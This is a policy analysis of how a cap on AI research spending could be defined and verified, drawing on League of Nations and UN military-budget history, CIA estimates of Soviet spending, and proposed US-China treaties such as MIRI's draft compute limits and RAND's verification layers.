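Counting spending by the **capability produced** comes closest to measuring what a cap is meant to limit. Shared training counts in full, because the model is equally capable whether a bank or an army uses it. Military fine-tuning takes more judgement, since better knowledge of one military database would probably not count, but a new method that improved planning or coding would. An auditor could test the military copy before and after fine-tuning on tasks unrelated to its mission. If its general performance rose by more than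 an agreed margin, the cost of the fine-tuning would count.

Such tests come too late to classify failed experiments, which use research resources without producing a better model. The regulator would have to classify work at the start by what it could reasonably be expected to produce, and correct the figure later. Work to reduce refusals is also difficult to classify, because a military copy that refuses less often may be no more capable than the original, though its users can do more with it. It would be sensible to exclude the cost of changing refusals from a cap on capability research and to regulate the use of such a model separately.

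The capability rule would be the best basis for a cap, with payment records used to check the amounts. It would require more access than the other two rules, including to classified models. But under those rules, a developer could do the same research and report less of it by finding a military sponsor.

### The case for and against a military exemption

A government might refuse to pass a cap that limited its own armed forces. It might also fear that inspectors would reveal which intelligence sources a model was trained on or what weapons it would control. The 1992 aircraft agreement had a broad security exception for similar reasons. If military work were exempt, a regulator could begin with civilian research, which makes up most of the developers' known spending.

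That argument depends on military spending staying small. The AI Arsenal alone would cost far more than the 2025 agreements, and exempting all military work would let the government use those chips to train general-purpose models without limit. The exemption would also give developers a new reason to seek military sponsors. A company that had used up its $10 billion allowance could offer its next training method to the Defense Department as a classified project. The department would want the result, and the government would be both enforcing the cap and paying for the work.

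Secrecy would make this difficult to detect. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares the problem with inspecting two Soviet missiles that had identical first stages, though a treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring neutrons, but a civilian and a military AI model can look the same, and no comparable physical signal separates them. The article suggests monitoring the compute used for military AI development, which is nearly the opposite of exempting it. That would work best on computers used only for military projects, and it would not show how to divide the compute for a general model with both military and commercial uses.

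An exemption for military work would also weaken any agreement between rival states, because each would worry most about the research it couldn't inspect. China could label projects in its civilian companies as military under military-civil fusion, and the US could do the same through its commercial contracts.

A narrower exemption would avoid some of these problems. It could cover only the fine-tuning of a finished model for a specific military task, up to 1% of the developer's cap. Under a $10 billion cap, that would be $100 million a year, the same as the average yearly ceiling of one of the 2025 agreements. Any further spending would count toward the cap. The developer would have to keep the resulting model, data and methods out of its general research. If it later used them in that research, a clawback like Formula One's would apply.

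Auditors with security clearance could check the payments, the chip-hours and the separation between the classified system and the developer's general model without publishing what the project was for. They could compare the general model's training records with the classified project's files, but it would be harder to check what employees who had worked on both carried from one to the other. The auditors would also need to report to someone outside the Defense Department, because the department would have ordered the work.

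## Attempts to limit military budgets, from the League of Nations to the United Nations

If a cap covered AI research in rival states, each government would have to rely on figures that the other side's officials prepared. Governments faced this problem from the 1920s to the 1980s, when they discussed limits on each other's military budgets, first at the League of Nations and then at the United Nations (UN). They never agreed on a limit, but their experts worked out in detail which parts of a state's spending outsiders could check.

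### The League's common accounts

The League of Nations' Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932. The delegates hoped to limit troops, ships and guns. They also considered limiting military spending, partly so that states could not make up for having fewer weapons by buying better ones.

A technical committee spent a year studying whether such a limit could work. The League of Nations' *Report of the Technical Committee* (1933) draws on documents from 29 of the 60 states at the conference. Those 29 states accounted for about 90% of the world's military spending. The committee finished examining 19 of them, including almost all the great military powers, and sent some governments 300 or 400 questions.

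The committee first had to decide what counted as military spending. Schools, railways and factories help a country to fight, so a broad definition would have covered much of what a modern state does. The committee counted only spending on armed forces in peacetime and on direct preparations for mobilisation. It expected this definition alone to lead to "endless disputes", so it added a list of items that would count, including subsidies to private arms makers. It admitted that the line between military and other spending was partly arbitrary.

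Each state would copy its figures into a standard table called the Model Statement. It would also fill in reconciliation tables showing how each figure had been moved there from the state's own accounts. An inspector could then trace the reported total back to published accounts without having to learn every country's bookkeeping first.

The limit would apply to payments during the year, because the sums parliaments voted in advance were only estimates. But a state could take delivery of weapons in December and pay for them in January. The committee therefore proposed that the limit cover a year's payments plus the value of any arms delivered but not yet paid for. An annual cap on AI research spending would need a similar rule for compute that a developer used in one year and paid for in the next. The committee found no way to limit the use of supplies a state had bought before the agreement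 began.

Military spending also rises and falls from year to year, and spending on large training runs may do the same. An earlier group of League experts had suggested a yearly limit averaged over four years, which a state could exceed by a small percentage in one year if it spent less in the others. The technical committee thought it was too early to endorse this proposal. It wanted the averaging period to be short enough that states could prove compliance within a reasonable time.

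### Checking the total and checking its parts

The committee concluded that outsiders could verify a state's total military spending "with a high degree of accuracy". Most of the money appeared under separate headings in the published accounts of the war, navy and air ministries. Inspectors would have to accept estimates or internal documents for the small part that was mixed in with civilian spending.

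The committee was much less confident about the parts of the total. The United States, Japan and the Irish Free State could separate only some of their spending on air forces, because aircraft belonged partly to other services. Spending on weapons was even harder to separate. Some states made and repaired weapons in their own workshops and recorded the wages and overheads under several headings, and they also kept weapons in depots with other supplies. New accounts could solve the first problem, but the second came from how the armed forces were organised, and the committee saw no simple accounting reform that would remove it.

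A cap on capability research spending would be harder to verify than a cap on total spending. The League's experience suggests that inspectors could become fairly sure of a developer's total spending and still be unable to verify how much of it went to capability research.

Even the total depended on each state's own auditors. Of the 19 states, 16 regularly published audited accounts, while Belgium, France and Romania had not done so for several years. The committee thought that some states would need at least 14 months after the end of the year to submit a Model Statement based on audited accounts, compared with the three months Formula One teams have to report under their sport's cost cap. The committee suggested that states also send a version based on the budget their parliaments had approved, so that inspectors would have something to work with in the meantime.

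An international commission would compare all these documents and ask for explanations. The committee thought the commission could check the totals without seeing secret papers. This was a reasonable way to authenticate the figures, because the commission could match each one to audited accounts. It was a weaker test of completeness. The commission could question a state if it had reason to believe that spending was missing, but it would seldom find such a reason in published accounts if the money had never passed through them.

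### Why equal budgets did not mean equal forces

The committee firmly opposed using budgets to compare the strength of different armed forces, partly because of exchange rates. Britain left the gold standard in September 1931, and the pound fell sharply against other currencies while prices inside Britain changed little. The committee worked out how this would affect two budgets that stayed the same in their own currencies.

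| Unchanged budget | Measured in | Year to September 1931 | Year to September 1932 | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British, £100 million | Dollars | $483 million | $360 million | Down 25% |
| British, £100 million | Francs | 12.4 billion | 9.1 billion | Down 26% |
| French, 12.5 billion francs | Pounds | £101 million | £140 million | Up 39% |
| French, 12.5 billion francs | Dollars | $490 million | $490 million | None |

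Costs also differed for reasons unrelated to currencies. Volunteer armies had to pay their soldiers more than conscript armies did. Two British torpedo boats built in the state dockyard at Portsmouth cost about £226 a ton, while two from the private company Vickers cost about £200. A country's budget might even fall while its defences improved, for example if it finished building a fortress one year and bought guns for it the next.

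The committee thought that comparing one country's figures from year to year was much more useful, as long as the country kept the same accounting rules, so it wanted to set each state's limit in its own currency and adjust it when prices changed. A state could ask the international commission to raise its limit if its arms had become seriously more expensive, and other states could ask the commission to lower it if those arms had become cheaper. The committee rejected an automatic formula based on price indexes. It conceded that the system would fail if prices changed very quickly and by different amounts in different countries. A cap on AI research spending would need larger and more frequent corrections, because the cost of a given capability falls so fast.

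### Why the conference adopted no limit

In May 1933 the delegations discussed whether to include a spending limit in the first disarmament treaty. The League of Nations' *Report of the National Defence Expenditure Commission to the General Commission* (1933) lists 18 delegations that thought a limit on total spending could start at once, including France, Poland, Belgium and the Scandinavian countries. Germany, Italy, Austria, Hungary, Bulgaria and Cuba wanted four or five years of compulsory publication first. Japan accepted the principle of a limit but did not think every state was ready. The United States thought publication was the quickest way to find out whether a limit would work, and Britain reserved its opinion.

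The delegations that wanted to wait pointed to unstable currencies and poor accounts. The US had just left the gold standard too, and some states were years behind with their accounts, in one case by 19 years. These delegations also argued that late accounts would disadvantage honest and punctual states, because inspectors could check those states first. The other side answered that every state would have the same 14 months to produce its accounts. France and Belgium promised to produce theirs on time.

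In June the conference settled for publication under international supervision and asked the technical committee to draft the rules. The League of Nations' *Instruments necessary for the Application of a System of Publicity* (1933) contains these rules, which the committee finished in December. States would promise not to reduce the detail of their published accounts in ways that hindered checking. The international commission would examine each state's figures before publishing them. If it disagreed with the figures, it could not change them, but it would publish a note next to them listing the corrections it thought necessary. An AI regulator could do the same when a developer and its auditor disagreed about how to classify a project.

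The German member stopped attending after 14 October 1933, the day Germany announced that it was leaving both the conference and the League. The conference faded out the next year without a treaty. Later in the decade, seven smaller European states tried to turn the publication rules into a separate agreement, but they also failed.

Germany soon showed how a state could have evaded the League's checks. From 1934 it paid arms makers partly with bills drawn on a shell company, Mefo, and backed by the central bank. This kept about 12 billion Reichsmarks of rearmament spending out of the published budget, where an inspector who traced every figure in the German accounts would not have found it. Better accounting rules would probably not have saved the conference, because Germany had decided to rearm, but the gaps in several countries' accounts gave reluctant governments a respectable reason to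 delay.

### The Soviet proposals for percentage cuts

After the Second World War, the Soviet Union took up the idea of limiting military budgets but showed little interest in common accounts. *Soviet Proposals for International Reduction of Military Budgets* (Becker 1977) counts more than 20 proposals in the two decades from 1948. Abraham Becker, an economist at the American research institute RAND, served on a UN expert group on the subject. The table shows some of the main proposals.

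| Year | Proposed cut | Provision for checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | At least a third within a year | None |
| 1956 | Up to 15% | An international body with free access to budget records |
| 1958 | 10–15% by the US, Britain, France and the Soviet Union | None |
| 1962 | Cuts in step with general disarmament | Inspectors with access to central financial offices |
| 1973 | 10% by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | None |

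The 1973 proposal would have given a tenth of the savings to developing countries, many of which welcomed it. Soviet diplomats presented percentage cuts as the simplest form of disarmament. In 1964 they argued that each state would remain "master in his own house", since it could choose what to cut and would not have to reveal how its forces were organised. They also argued that equal percentage cuts by states of roughly equal strength would not change the balance between them.

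China objected in 1973 that the five states were far from equal, so cutting their budgets by the same percentage would preserve the two superpowers' lead. A weaker AI power could make the same objection to a treaty that cut every country's research by the same proportion.

Western governments objected mainly that nobody could compare the budgets or check the cuts. The American delegate complained in 1964 that the Soviet side used "military budgets" and "military expenditures" interchangeably. The Soviet Union published only a single total for defence, and many Western analysts suspected the government of hiding large sums elsewhere in the state's accounts. The British diplomat Donald Maitland told the UN in 1973 that the proposal amounted to "arbitrary and unverifiable deductions from an unknown quantity".

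In 1958 the French delegate, Jules Moch, proposed that financial experts study the main powers' budgets, put them into a uniform format and find ways to inspect each state's books before anyone agreed on cuts. The Soviet Union objected to this order, and in 1964 its delegate was willing to discuss verification only once states had agreed to cut. He said that the League's years of technical study had produced methods for submitting comparable data but no agreement to cut spending, and that the effort had ended with the Second World War. Becker notes that the Soviet Union by then accepted strong inspection rights only as part of general and complete disarmament, which was a distant prospect.

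Neither order of work was obviously wrong, because both carry risks. If experts work first, governments can use the study as an excuse to postpone a decision. If diplomats agree on a percentage first, they may later find that they interpreted it differently, as the US and the European Community did with their limit on aircraft support. At the end of 1963, the US and the Soviet Union coordinated small cuts in their military budgets without any accounting, though both apparently had other reasons to make them. Cuts without accounting work only while each side would be content to cut anyway.

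### Why a spending limit needs more information than a weapons limit

By the 1970s the superpowers could verify some arms agreements without inspectors. Their treaties relied on "national technical means", meaning a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence. According to *Verification*, a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the phrase first appeared in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Analysts could count missile silos and submarines under construction in satellite photographs.

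Becker argued that a limit on military spending needed more information from the states themselves than a limit on weapons did. Satellites could not photograph a budget, and no other outside surveillance could replace disclosure, so most of the information had to come from the other government. In his view, any arms agreement has to be fair in the sacrifices it asks for, help keep the competition stable, and be verifiable, and each of these takes information. The less a state is willing to disclose, the looser the agreement has to be.

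In the 1970s an American scholar suggested testing Soviet budget documents by rigorously auditing a sample, so that the government would not have to publish large amounts of new data. But he acknowledged that an auditor might learn more about the Soviet economy from that sample than from the published data it replaced. For a secretive state, a smaller disclosure can thus be more intrusive than a larger one if outsiders are allowed to test it properly. AI developers would have a similar worry about letting a foreign auditor trace even a few training runs.

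In *Prospects for agreement to limit Soviet and American military expenditure* (Becker, 1977), his testimony to Congress, Becker observed that SALT I, the 1972 agreements on nuclear arms, had not reduced what either side spent on strategic forces. A state that can't build more missiles can spend the money on better ones, as the League's delegates had feared. Becker saw clear advantages in restraining budgets too, but he listed four obstacles: defining and measuring military spending, the effect of a limit on each side's security, verification, and Soviet secrecy.

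### The UN's reporting table

The UN General Assembly approved the cut that the Soviet Union proposed in 1973, but the other permanent members of the Security Council did not carry it out. At Mexico's suggestion, the Assembly also asked a group of experts to study the problem. The Soviet expert and the others approved the group's report in 1974, but the Soviet government did not support the technical work that followed. In 1976, a second group recommended that all states report their military spending in a standard form. Becker called this a small step towards limits.

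After trials with volunteer states, the General Assembly adopted a reporting table in December 1980. Its columns cover forces, such as land, naval and air, and its rows cover types of cost: personnel, operations and maintenance, procurement and construction, and R&D. The R&D row has two parts, one for basic and applied research and one for development, testing and evaluation. A state that fills in the whole table therefore discloses how much its armed forces spend on research and which forces the research is for.

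Filing a report is voluntary. More than 120 of the UN's 193 members have filed at least once, and around 80 filed annually in the peak years of the early 2000s. Since the mid-2010s, the annual number has often been less than a third of the membership. The UN publishes the reports but does not check them. Its staff don't compare the figures with national accounts or publish corrections next to them, both of which the League's draft would have required.

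States can also choose less detailed forms, which tend to make R&D spending harder to identify. China began reporting in 2007. Its public defence budget accounts divide spending into three categories: personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment. Equipment includes research, testing, purchases and repairs, so a reader can't tell how much was spent on research.

UNIDIR's *Investing in Security* (2005), a collection from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes other gaps in official figures. Some military costs appear in the budgets of other ministries, and armed forces may earn money from their own businesses. For years, Chile paid for imported arms with copper revenue that never entered the regular budget. The collection also stresses that spending measures what a government puts into its armed forces, and that the same money can buy very different forces depending on how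 it is spent.

### Comparing prices in two countries

The UN's experts also studied how to convert one country's military spending into another's prices. Market exchange rates mainly reflect trade and investment, so they may differ greatly from the relative costs of soldiers and tanks. The experts proposed military price indexes, to measure inflation in each country's military costs, and purchasing power parities, which are exchange rates based on what the same goods and services cost in each country. In 1985 they reported that both were feasible if states supplied detailed prices. The states that did so were mostly Western and did not include the Soviet Union.

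Even perfect price data do not give a single answer. In the invented example below, Country A has fewer soldiers and more tanks than Country B. Soldiers are expensive in A and cheap in B.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 1 million | 2 million |
| Tanks bought this year | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Cost at A's prices ($20,000 a soldier, $5 million a tank) | $40 billion | $50 billion |
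| Cost at B's prices (1,000 roubles a soldier, 1 million roubles a tank) | 5 billion roubles | 4 billion roubles |

B spends 25% more than A when both budgets are measured at A's prices, but 20% less at B's prices. Each country can truthfully claim that the other spends more, because each uses more of what is cheap at home and expensive abroad. Negotiators could average the two results, but they would have to agree on the average before they knew whom it favoured. The same problem would arise between a country with cheap researchers and scarce chips and one with plentiful chips and expensive researchers.

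### How the CIA estimated Soviet spending

The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) made its own estimate of Soviet military spending rather than wait for the Soviet Union to publish better figures. Its analysts used satellite photographs and other intelligence to list Soviet troops, ships, aircraft and missiles, and to work out how much new equipment the factories produced each year. They then estimated what each item would cost to build, staff and maintain in the United States, and added up the results in dollars. They also made estimates in roubles to judge the burden of defence on the Soviet economy.

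In the dollar totals, analysts valued Soviet conscripts at American rates of pay, so a pay rise for American soldiers made Soviet spending appear to grow. The rouble totals depended on a few known Soviet prices. In 1976 the CIA concluded that the prices it had been using were much too low, and it raised its estimate of the Soviet defence burden from 6–8% of national output to 11–13%.

Most of the increase came from the new prices rather than from newly discovered forces. The new prices meant that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than the CIA had believed. Its count of weapons had been far more reliable than its estimate of their cost. If a treaty had limited Soviet spending to 10% of national output, the US would have gone from reporting compliance to reporting a breach without seeing any more tanks.

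The Soviet government finally gave a more realistic figure in May 1989. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, told the new parliament that the defence budget for that year was 77.3 billion roubles. The previously published figure was 20.2 billion. The government soon released a breakdown.

| Soviet defence budget for 1989 | Billion roubles |
|---|---|
| Pay and upkeep of the forces | 20.2 |
| Weapons and equipment | 32.6 |
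| R&D | 15.3 |
| Construction | 4.6 |
| Pensions and other costs | 4.6 |
| **Total** | **77.3** |

The old total had covered only pay and upkeep. It left out all R&D, which alone equalled about three-quarters of that total. A 10% cut in the published budget would have saved 2 billion roubles, but the Soviet Union could have cancelled it out by raising unpublished spending by 3.5%. Western analysts had been right about the hidden spending, though the CIA thought even 77.3 billion roubles was too low.

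### Why research was the hardest part to estimate

The CIA's method worked best for things analysts could count, such as submarines, because an engineer could estimate the cost of building one of the same size. Research may produce only a report or a failed prototype, and a photograph of a design bureau does not show what the people inside are working on. Many Soviet institutes also did both civilian and military work.

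For R&D, the CIA therefore relied mainly on Soviet statistics on science spending and the number of scientists, and then estimated the military share. Both steps were weak, because the statistics came from the government whose figures the CIA was trying to check, and the military share depended heavily on judgement. The CIA regarded R&D as the least certain part of its total. The wide range in Georgetown's estimate of China's military AI research came from similar assumptions.

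Weapons can give some clues to past research, since a new fighter aircraft must have had a development programme. But the aircraft may appear ten years after the spending began, and a cancelled project may never appear. Outside estimates based on weapons could help historians or show that a government's claims were wildly wrong, but an inspector could not use them to determine whether a state had exceeded its research budget by 10% last year.

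### Reporting as a confidence-building measure

Becker had hoped that a standard UN form would give the Soviet Union a way to become gradually more open. The Soviet Union began using the form in 1990, after Gorbachev's announcement. The decision to disclose more came from politics inside the Soviet Union rather than from the form, but the form gave the government categories that other states already understood.

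European states then made the reports part of a regional agreement. Under the Vienna Document of 1990, the members of what is now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) exchange their military budgets each year, using the UN's categories. They can ask each other for clarification, so a state has a routine way to question a sudden rise before becoming alarmed. The agreement sets no limit on budgets, so states have less reason to hide high figures.

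Around 2000, Argentina and Chile, which had come close to war in 1978, asked the UN's economic commission for Latin America to design a common method for measuring their defence spending. The commission published the method in 2001. Using an outside body let the two governments settle what to count without either having to accept the other's definitions. The method made their figures easier to compare. It helped that relations had already improved and that neither country was trying to enforce a cap on the other.

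## Proposed agreements between rival states on AI research

The United Nations publishes the military budgets that governments send it but does not check them. A limit on AI research in the United States and China would need stronger evidence, because each government would have to rely on accounts that companies kept under the other's laws. For more than a decade, China kept American inspectors from fully examining the audits of Chinese companies listed in New York. It agreed to full inspections in 2022, after Congress threatened to remove those companies from US exchanges. That threat would not work on Zhipu or MiniMax, which are listed in Hong Kong.

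Proposed US–China agreements on AI rely mostly on evidence other than financial records, such as the number of chips in a building or what an engineer tells an inspector. They also tend to limit computing or ban certain research rather than cap budgets.

### A draft treaty that limits compute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, wants governments to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone can build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty. The US and China would lead a coalition of states that would stop making AI more capable, perhaps for decades, while people kept using existing models. A spending cap is a milder measure because it would slow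 research without stopping it.

The draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they use. The costs in the table are based on a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, as in the earlier example of one model under two rules.

| Operations in the training run | Rule | Cost of renting the chips |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^24 | Ban | Over $1.4 million |
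| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | $14,000 to $1.4 million |
| Less than 10^22 | No approval or monitoring | Under $14,000 |

The ban would start at a hundredth of the compute threshold in California's SB 53, so it would cover new training runs the size of DeepSeek-R1's, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would do enormous harm.

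To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate existing chips and track new ones as they left the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed above, they would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so an owner who obeyed the chip limit could not easily break the training ban. But the same unmonitored chips could perform 10^22 operations in 18 days.

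Sixty such clusters could in theory share a run of 10^24 operations and finish it in about a month. Splitting one run among distant sites is difficult, and the draft would restrict research that made this kind of evasion easier, as well as research that brings superintelligence closer. A limit on compute alone would not be enough, because algorithms keep improving. At the eight-month halving rate mentioned earlier, a run of 10^24 operations two years from now would achieve as much as one of 8 × 10^24 today.

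Scher and colleagues give practical reasons for counting compute. AI chips are expensive and specialised, frontier development takes thousands of them, and only a few companies can make them. Money has none of these properties, and a budget limit would also require negotiators to compare dollars with yuan, whereas a computing operation is the same in both countries. Attempts to compare military budgets failed because of the same currency problem.

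Banning a type of research also means inspectors don't have to measure how much of it a company does. An employee may know that a forbidden project exists without knowing whether the company has spent $9.9 billion or $10.1 billion this year. But the treaty has to define the forbidden research, which is at least as hard as defining capability research for a cap. A vague definition would also put researchers at greater risk under a ban, because they could face prison for a project that would only have counted toward the spending total under a cap.

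Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up the American lead in AI, impose costs on industry and risk exposing secrets. They say the political will for it does not yet exist and suggest building up to it in stages.

### Research that needs only eight chips

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) asks how inspectors could enforce the draft treaty's research bans. Scher begins with a study by Peter Barnett, also at MIRI, of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations had needed less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, or about 10^21 operations in total, which would be a problem for any limit on spending or compute.

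At $2 per H100-hour, 10^21 operations cost about $1,400. Eight H100s would cost about $250,000 to buy, or $140,000 a year to rent. If auditors allowed a tolerance of $50 million on a $10 billion cap, that $50 million could rent eight chips for a year for each of about 350 research teams. Salaries would cost far more than the chips, but auditors could still easily miss a few researchers in the payroll of a large company or ministry.

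Scher considers clusters of this size effectively undetectable, because he knows of no method that could reliably find them all. The draft treaty would not forbid them, since its limit is 16 chips. Only the research ban would apply, and inspectors would have to find out what the owner was doing with the chips.

The finding counts every innovation equally, but those that needed little compute may have mattered less, so the share of progress that would escape the limits could be less than half. Researchers at AI companies also report that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail in large ones. Scher cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. A team with eight chips might find a promising method, but to learn whether it would improve a frontier model, the team would need a larger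 cluster, which inspectors would be more likely to notice.

A limit on spending or compute could reduce large experiments while leaving many small ones untouched. That may be acceptable for a cap meant to slow research, but a treaty meant to stop research would also have to address small experiments.

### Twenty-eight ways to check a research ban

Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms and groups them by what they target.

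| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, search warrants |
| Organisations that have declared themselves | 12 | Resident auditors, records on request, AI review of code |
| Chips that inspectors already monitor | 5 | Review of training code, checks on what users ask models to do |
| The spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Better security for model weights and algorithms |

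Five of the 28 proposals are not verification in the usual sense. Under one, world leaders would announce that secret AI research is a serious offence even if a superior orders it.

Resident auditors would work full time inside high-risk organisations such as today's leading developers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at American nuclear power plants since 1978. The auditors would belong to the verification authority, which signatory states might staff jointly. In that case, Chinese officials could work at OpenAI and American officials at DeepSeek. Admitting foreign officials would be a much bigger concession than admitting the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes, because a company can accept those evaluators without dealing with a foreign government.

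Record-keeping is easier to accept than resident auditors. A company would keep meeting notes, code changes and logs of its computing jobs, and give inspectors whichever they requested. It might also keep a digitally signed ledger of its code, so that nobody could rewrite the history later. Inspectors could compare the records with products the company had released. Records can't reveal work that nobody wrote down, and Scher rates them as weaker evidence than resident auditors would provide.

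Whistleblowers could help to find that work. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher would copy the rewards, the anonymity and the protection against retaliation, and might add asylum for the informant's family. But a government running a secret project is unlikely to pay penalties that could cover the rewards, so a treaty body would need its own fund. The informant might also face a charge of treason, which is a stronger deterrent than the job loss a financial whistleblower risks.

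Another mechanism would detect the results of hidden research rather than the research. A team that found a better method on a small secret cluster would want to use it on a large one, and inspectors would already be monitoring most of the large ones. They could require an automated review of all training code on those clusters to look for unfamiliar methods. The review could not stop a state from using the method in a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

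Some of the mechanisms would be weak against a determined state. Companies could have five or more employees from different divisions certify that no banned research was under way, but a competent violator would choose employees who did not know about the research or would lie. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, but no member has ever done so.

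Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence to work best against secret projects, and automated reviews to work best at declared companies. He guesses that criminalizing frontier research would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but he calls this figure speculative. He also assumes in this estimate that people do the research, though he expects AI systems to do much of it by the time any treaty takes effect. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any staff, so few people could report it.

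### What financial intelligence can detect

Scher mentions financial intelligence only briefly, as a way to detect chip rentals and hiring. Governments already use it against terrorism, sanctions evasion and the spread of nuclear technology. Banks report suspicious payments to a national agency, which compares them with company registers, customs records and tips from other countries. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury also obtained records from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions.

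A large AI project would leave traces in its spending and power use. At the 2025 price, 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a few electric ovens, so 10,000 H100s would draw around 13 megawatts before cooling.

| Trace | What it could reveal | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | A new company that pays a reseller tens of millions of dollars | Eight chips, or chips from a domestic maker |
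| Rentals | Large regular payments to a cloud company from a customer with no obvious business | Small accounts, or time on a state's own machines |
| Hiring | Well-known researchers who move to the same obscure employer | Staff who stay on a university's payroll |
| Power contracts | A new connection for many megawatts | An office cluster, or a large one inside an existing factory or military base |

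State-funded work is harder to detect than private work of the same size. A Chinese ministry could buy Chinese chips in yuan through a state bank, and no foreign bank would see the payment. Such purchases are becoming more likely. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China has ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it may buy under licence, while it builds up its own chip industry (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Export controls may slow Chinese research, but they also push purchases into a market that American investigators can't easily observe.

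Rentals of advanced chips abroad may become easier to trace. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to such chips in overseas data centres. To comply, the data centres' owners will presumably need better records of who their customers are, which a treaty body could also use.

The US can also observe more of China's foreign purchases than China can observe of America's, because many international payments are in dollars and so pass through American banks. China might not accept a treaty that relied heavily on payment records. However, American developers are beginning to publish audited accounts, which Chinese officials can read.

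Even a complete record of a project's payments would show what the project could do rather than what it did. The record would be more useful for choosing a site to inspect. For example, an unexplained power contract might be enough reason for an inspector to request a visit.

### RAND's six layers and checks at the data centre

Inspectors who reach a data centre still have to find out what its chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review, describes six ways to do this. It divides the job into checking that a company's declared computing was what the company claimed, and checking that there was no undeclared computing. These are the same tests of authentication and completeness used for payments, applied to chips.

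| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Features inside chips | Chips keep protected traces of their own activity | Basic versions exist, but a rival state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips | Needs new devices and methods of analysis |
| Power meters and other sensors | Measurements show how hard the chips are working, and trusted computers repeat some of the work | Needs new sensors and has unsolved technical problems |
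| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and surveillance | In use already, but hard for third parties to verify |

Baker and colleagues think each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. States would combine several so that the system would still work if one failed.

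In a check with sensors, the company might keep its code, its data and saved copies of the model from different points in training. Inspectors would then choose short stretches of the work at random and repeat them on a small cluster that both governments have secured. If the results match, the company did that work. Sampling can be efficient. If 1% of the stretches were false, 300 random repeats would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

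Power meters would then help show whether the declared work accounted for everything the chips did. But suppose a cluster has 10,000 chips and inspectors can't estimate a job's efficiency to better than 10%. The company could run the declared job more efficiently than it admitted and use about 1,000 chips' worth of computing for something else. That would be more than a hundred times what many of the innovations in Barnett's study needed.

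Inspectors who repeat the work would have to allow small mismatches, because chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation, and a company might hide a change within those mismatches. It might also write code that passes the check while doing something else. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but expect that states could get past the chip and sensor layers until engineers have made substantial progress. Almost a year later, Scher also concluded that checks on chip use needed significant research before anyone could rely on them.

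The RAND study covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months. That scope suits a limit on large training runs and would also help with the largest part of a developer's research budget, but it does little about small experiments. Even a perfect record of what ran on the chips would not settle how to classify it. Software may be able to tell training from inference by power use and memory traffic, but Scher thinks most realistic definitions of banned research would be harder to apply than that distinction.

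### What inspectors would learn

In early 1963 the US and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, while the US wanted seven. Inspections mattered because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but every visit was also a chance to spy. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

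In *Proving the Negative*, an article in the American national security publication War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) uses this history as a warning about AI agreements. He imagines a modest deal in which the US and China announce any training run above a certain size and let monitors check it. The deal would only give each side some warning, without restricting its progress. Even so, the monitors might need to know how many chips a site had, how they were connected, how busy they were and what they were running. They could then work out how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power and which sites did national security work.

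Verification is hardest when permitted and forbidden work happen in the same place. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how this affects arms control. Daley uses its comparison of missile silos, which are easy to identify from outside, with biotechnology, where the same tank can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. He places AI between the two. A large data centre is easy to see, but it may serve customers, researchers and spies at once. Exempting military work would not keep inspectors away from secrets, because they would have to look closely to confirm where the exempt work began.

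Supporters of verification reply that automation can allow more checks while revealing less to human inspectors. Scher suggests that an AI system could read a company's code and report only whether it had found a banned method. RAND's layers rely on similar techniques to protect models, data and code, and exempt small-scale computing. Daley agrees that remote sensors and automated analysis can be less intrusive than human visitors, but points out that better analysis also extracts more information from whatever a state discloses. A series of simple compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory ran experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images and data on power use and hiring. The rival could also store the reports and study them later with better AI.

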